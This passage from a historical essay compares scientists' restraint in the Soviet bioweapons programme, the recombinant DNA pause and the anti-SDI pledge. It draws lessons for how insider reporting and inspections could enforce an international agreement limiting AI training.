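*Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999) is the memoir of Ken Alibek, an army doctor who joined Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, in 1975 and rose to be its first deputy chief. In his first weeks, an officer of the KGB, the Soviet security service, told him that a treaty banned this work. The officer said the United States had signed it too, but "we believe that the Americans are lying". Alibek also believed this, having heard since school that the capitalist countries wanted to destroy the Soviet Union. The conversation took five minutes, and he says no official ever raised a question of ethics with him again.

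After the briefing, a friend still asked Alibek how doctors could do such work, and after about four months Alibek tried to leave. He posted a letter to his father from a city five hours away, hoping that the KGB would not intercept it, and asked him to appeal to the defence minister for a transfer. The minister replied that the country could not spare his son. Alibek felt trapped, then flattered, and he stayed, as did everyone else in his training group.

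His briefing was typical. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) draws on a history of the programme that Zilinskas wrote with Milton Leitenberg. All the former weapons scientists they interviewed had attended KGB briefings about an American programme, although some found the briefings a crude appeal to patriotism. They interviewed only about a dozen such scientists, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

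Zilinskas thinks that senior intelligence officials must have seen evidence that the American programme had closed, but did not necessarily pass it on. Some scientists had a reason to encourage the belief that it was still running. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, wanted money to catch up with Western genetics, and probably argued that the Pentagon would use the new techniques for weapons. He reportedly said that the party would never fund ten new drugs but would fully support one weapon.

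Beginning in 1965, the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American weapons research. After November 1969, a double agent told the Soviets that the American biological programme was continuing in secret. Leitenberg concluded from interviews with Soviet officials that this did not affect the Soviet decision to break the treaty. But he and Zilinskas think it may have led the Soviets to greatly expand anthrax production, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012).

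### Pasechnik's defection and Alibek's visit

In October 1989, Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of Biopreparat's institute in Leningrad, became the organisation's first scientist to defect when he failed to return from a business trip to Paris. He went to Britain, where he described the programme to British and American officials. At a meeting in Moscow about limiting the damage, one of Alibek's colleagues proposed killing Pasechnik, but a KGB officer cut the discussion short.

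Pasechnik gave Western governments inside evidence they had lacked, but it did not stop the programme. The United States and Britain protested privately in March 1990. Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen further occasions, up to July 1991, when their leaders and officials pressed the Soviet government to close the programme. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, knew about it and repeatedly denied that it existed.

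In the inequality from the first section, detection was now certain but the penalty was small. Western leaders kept the matter quiet because they did not want a public quarrel to weaken Gorbachev or endanger other arms agreements. Alibek says this gave the programme two more years to develop weapons. According to Zilinskas, the public did not learn Pasechnik's name until 1994.

Western pressure led to an exchange of visits. In December 1991 Alibek and twelve other Soviet scientists, officers and officials toured four American sites that Soviet intelligence thought suspicious. A supposed test chamber turned out to be a store of road salt. At Fort Detrick in Maryland, once the centre of the American programme, Alibek found two anthrax specialists, while the Soviet programme had two thousand. In a disused building at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas, he picked up a notebook dated 1973. By then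 he was convinced that the Americans had ended their programme.

Back in Moscow, the head of Biopreparat attached a summary to the delegation's report, claiming the visit proved the opposite. Military officials used the report to recommend that offensive research continue. Alibek called this "the last straw" and resigned from Biopreparat. Later in 1992 he fled to the United States, where he gave officials a much fuller account than Pasechnik could.

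Other events besides the visit probably helped change his mind. He had lobbied to close the programme before he went, and had submitted his resignation from the army after the failed coup of August 1991. The Soviet Union dissolved within days of his return, which left him, a Kazakh, feeling like a foreigner in Russia and made it easier to leave. The visit removed the programme's remaining justification, and the false summary showed him that his superiors would continue the programme anyway.

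Alibek's memoir also calls for some caution. It opens with a meeting to plan anthrax warheads for SS-18 missiles, but Leitenberg and Zilinskas found that nobody ever completed such a system. Alibek also later worked in American biodefence, where his knowledge of the Soviet threat was valuable.

Other members of the delegation reacted differently to the same buildings. Lev Sandakchiev, who ran a Soviet virus laboratory, said during the tour that the Americans were "doing nothing here", yet he kept his job. The military members still suspected a trick, and one climbed a water tower to check that it was real.

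### The recombinant DNA pause

Scientists have sometimes paused their research without waiting for rivals to do the same. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and to copy the combined DNA, known as recombinant DNA, inside bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put genes from a virus that causes tumours in animals into a bacterium related to one that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after colleagues worried that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer.

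In July 1974, Berg and ten other leading researchers published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would insert DNA from animal viruses, including those linked to cancer. They did not ask anyone to stop their other recombinant DNA research.

The pause lasted about seven months and had no legal force, but there is no well-known case of anyone breaking it. In February 1975 around 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace it with safety precautions matched to the risk of each experiment. They still ruled out a few of the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research, turned these ideas into binding conditions for its grants in 1976. It later relaxed many of them as evidence suggested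 that the dangers were smaller than scientists had feared.

These biologists were competing hard, and whoever did an important experiment first would get the credit. But the pause also delayed their rivals, so nobody fell far behind by observing it. Few laboratories could do the work, and most of their leaders knew one another. A scientist who broke the pause could get credit for the result only by publishing it, which would also reveal the violation.

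None of this applied to a secret programme. In 1971 the Soviet government issued a top-secret order giving priority to military biotechnology, so while Western biologists were pausing, Soviet institutes were being built to use the same techniques in weapons. There is no evidence that Soviet scientists did any of the postponed experiments during those seven months, but the biologists who had paused would not have known if they had. Zilinskas notes that most Soviet microbiologists did not yet understand molecular biology.

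### Refusing Star Wars money

In 1983 President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme to develop defences, some of them in space, against nuclear missiles. Critics called it "Star Wars". When SDI's research office began recruiting academics in spring 1985, it received about 3,000 inquiries. The same spring, physicists at Cornell University and the University of Illinois began collecting colleagues' signatures on a pledge, quoted by the American Physical Society, "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds".

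By October the pledge had reached more than 40 campuses, according to The Harvard Crimson's *A Commendable Stand* (1985). At Illinois, 53 of the 73 physics faculty had signed by the end of September, according to Physics Today. By May 1986, 3,700 faculty and 2,800 graduate students had signed, including majorities in 59 physics departments, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*.

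A survey of 549 randomly chosen members of the American Physical Society in the same article helps explain this. Respondents thought, by 83% to 11%, that the Soviet Union could find effective countermeasures to any system that worked against its current weapons. Most opposed deploying SDI, although 77% favoured basic laboratory research on it. Scientists who believe that a rival can counter a new weapon have little reason to hurry to build it first, and they have a reason to refuse to work on it.

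Scientists at industrial and government laboratories usually could not choose who funded their work, so for some, promising to refuse SDI money would have meant promising to resign. A group of them instead circulated a letter asking Congress to limit SDI to exploratory research. Academics faced some pressure too. Donald Hicks, a senior Pentagon official, said he was not interested in funding researchers who spoke out against the department's aims.

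The pledge did little to slow the programme directly. An SDI official pointed out that very little of the programme's research was basic science and that only a small share of engineers had signed. Even at Cornell, the head of electrical engineering estimated that a fifth to a quarter of faculty members were interested in SDI contracts. SDI could therefore find willing researchers among those who had not signed.

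The pledge had more chance of influencing Congress, because it showed that many leading physicists did not think the shield would work. Congress regularly gave SDI less than Reagan requested, but lawmakers had other reasons for caution, including the cost and existing arms treaties. SDI's budget still more than doubled between 1985 and 1987. The programme continued under its original name until 1993, after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

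### How the four cases differ

| Case | Belief about rivals | Secrecy | Freedom to leave | Did the restraint bind everyone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Germany might get the bomb first, until late 1944 | Very high | Rotblat could leave but not say why | There was no agreed restraint |
| Soviet biological weapons | The United States was secretly breaking the treaty | Extreme | Almost none until the Soviet Union collapsed | On paper, but without inspections |
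| Recombinant DNA | Other laboratories might publish first | Low | High | In practice, nearly everyone known to be able to do the work |
| Star Wars pledge | The Soviet Union could counter a shield | Low on campuses | High for academics, lower for laboratory staff | Only those who signed |

Secrecy was the main reason objectors stayed isolated from one another. Rotblat could not explain himself to his colleagues, and Alibek had to hide his attempt to leave. Cornell's physicists worked openly, so they could put a pledge on a table and see the signatures accumulate. Openness also let biologists see whether others were observing the pause, and that mattered more than the others' motives.

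Scientists' freedom to refuse work on Star Wars made a large protest possible, but the protest did not stop the programme. Only the DNA pause stopped the work it was meant to stop, and it was the only voluntary restraint that nearly every relevant competitor observed. It also required much less than the others, since it postponed a few experiments for some months during peacetime. An AI company that paused for seven months might lose customers worth billions of dollars, and its staff could not assume that every capable rival was publishing its results.

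### Enforcing an agreement on AI

Suppose the United States and China agreed to stop training AI models above a certain size. If an American company secretly continued, an employee could tell the government, which would want to know. The employee might lose their job and a lot of money, but could hire a lawyer and work elsewhere. If the government secretly continued, an employee of its project would have to expose the government, perhaps by giving secrets to a foreign state, and could go to prison.

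State insiders may face prosecution even if they tell the public rather than a foreign government. *Post-Soviet Sakharovs* (Waller, 2016) describes how Russia prosecuted Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist at a secret Moscow laboratory, after he objected that it was developing the nerve agent Novichok in violation of its commitments.

The Soviet case suggests roughly how rarely insiders expose a state programme. If 5,000 people at Biopreparat knew its purpose and one of them exposed it in fifteen years, the rate was about 13 in a million per person per year, which is within the range of Grimes's estimates for three American secrets. At the Biopreparat rate, a project with 50 insiders would have less than a 1% chance of exposure in ten years. This estimate is very weak, because it rests on one defection and nobody knows how many of the staff understood the programme's purpose. But the rate would have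 to be many times higher for insiders alone to police a small state project.

Company insiders are therefore more likely to expose a breach, as long as the company is separate from the state. A government that wanted to break the agreement could give a company a classified contract and require security clearances for the staff working on it. Those staff would then be in a position closer to Alibek's than to an ordinary OpenAI employee's. An international whistleblower programme would have to offer such people asylum as well as money, and an agreement between states would still need inspections.

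Pasechnik's experience also suggests that governments should agree in advance on what happens after a credible report. If they can keep the report quiet for diplomatic reasons, the person who took the risk may achieve very little. An agreement could require an inspection within a fixed number of days, and a public announcement if the accused country refused it.

Inspections could also make insiders more willing to talk. In the earlier example, an 80% chance that all 50 insiders accepted the race as an excuse left about a 12% chance of a report. If convincing evidence that the rival was complying cut that 80% to 40%, then even with no change in the insiders' courage or protection, the chance of a report would rise to about 26%.

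For this to work, the evidence has to reach the staff. Alibek saw the American sites himself, while the government received a report with a false summary. Inspectors could publish their findings for employees on both sides to read, and some of the engineers who build the models could join the visits. They know what a hidden training project would look like, and their colleagues may trust them more than they trust an official.

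The historical cases give only limited support to the idea that proof of a rival's compliance would free staff to object. The best example is one man who already had doubts and whose country was collapsing, and the colleague who agreed with him stayed in his job. At Los Alamos, only Rotblat left when the German threat disappeared. The cases are also famous ones, chosen because participants later wrote or spoke about them, so they exclude any secret programme that was never exposed. They make it reasonable to expect that some staff would object, but not to predict how many. An anonymous survey of AI staff before and after the first inspections would give a much better answer, provided it also covered their other reasons for carrying on.
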